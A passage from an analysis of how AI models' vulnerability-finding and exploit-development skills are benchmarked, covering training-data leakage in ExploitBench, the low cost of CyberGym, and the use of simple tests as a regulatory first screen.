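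OpenAI's results on exploit development show a much larger drop. Concerned about leakage, the company built a version of ExploitBench using flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on it, down from 100% on the original, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, down from 78.5%. Leakage may not be the only cause. The original flaws all had a known or strongly suspected route to running an attacker's code, and some of the newer ones may not. OpenAI also describes the newer results as the rate at which the models ran such code, so partial progress may not have counted. Leaving out partial progress could explain some of Sol's drop but not Astra's, because Astra had already reached the top score on every original flaw.

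Testers can avoid flaws a model may have seen in training by using only those made public after its training data ended, but this leaves few cases. Even among VulnCheck's 495 newly exploited flaws from the first half of 2026, many were in products whose source code is not public. If one in ten were usable, testers would have about 50, enough to distinguish a very good model from a poor one but not two good ones from each other. Each new model would also need a fresh set of flaws, so scores from different years would be hard to compare.

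Testers could avoid leakage entirely by running the model on today's code, sealing its ranked reports with a digital fingerprint as Anthropic does in its ledger, and waiting a year to see which flaws attackers use. But they would have to keep quiet about real flaws while users were at risk. If they reported the flaws instead, maintainers would fix some of them. Attackers would not use those, so the model's best findings would be missing from the score.

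### The case for simple tests

Despite these limits, there is a good case for simple benchmarks. Running a typical 2025 model on all of CyberGym cost about $3,000 in model fees, and the grading needs no expert, whereas checking 1,000 reports by hand cost $200,000 in the earlier example. Anyone can repeat the test, and the scores are comparable because every model gets the same tasks. A more realistic test may give the public less information if only a few laboratories can afford to run it.

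Wang and colleagues also argue that their simple CyberGym score predicts how well a model finds real flaws. They ran two models on 431 open-source projects without giving them a description of any flaw. GPT-5, which had scored higher on CyberGym, produced 56 crashes, from which people confirmed 22 previously unknown flaws. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and 7 such flaws. Two models are too few to establish a pattern.

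Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) defend simple tests as a first screen in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, which examines how much testing the European Union can fairly require of AI developers. If a model fails even when told where the flawed code is, it is unlikely to succeed in the real world, and a regulator can stop testing. Success is only weak evidence of danger, so it should lead to a harder and more expensive test. They also point out that a saturated test provides little information. The best models of 2026 pass most of the simple tests, so screening is now useful mainly for smaller and cheaper models.

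Screening works less well for judging defensive benefit. A model that fails a test can be ruled out as dangerous, but one that passes may still be a poor auditor if most of its reports are false. Simple benchmarks could fix part of this with little extra work. CyberGym's graders already run every input a model submits. They could also ask the model which findings it would send to a maintainer, and publish the share of those that are wrong next to the share of flaws it found. That would distinguish model A from model B, at least for flaws that cause a crash.
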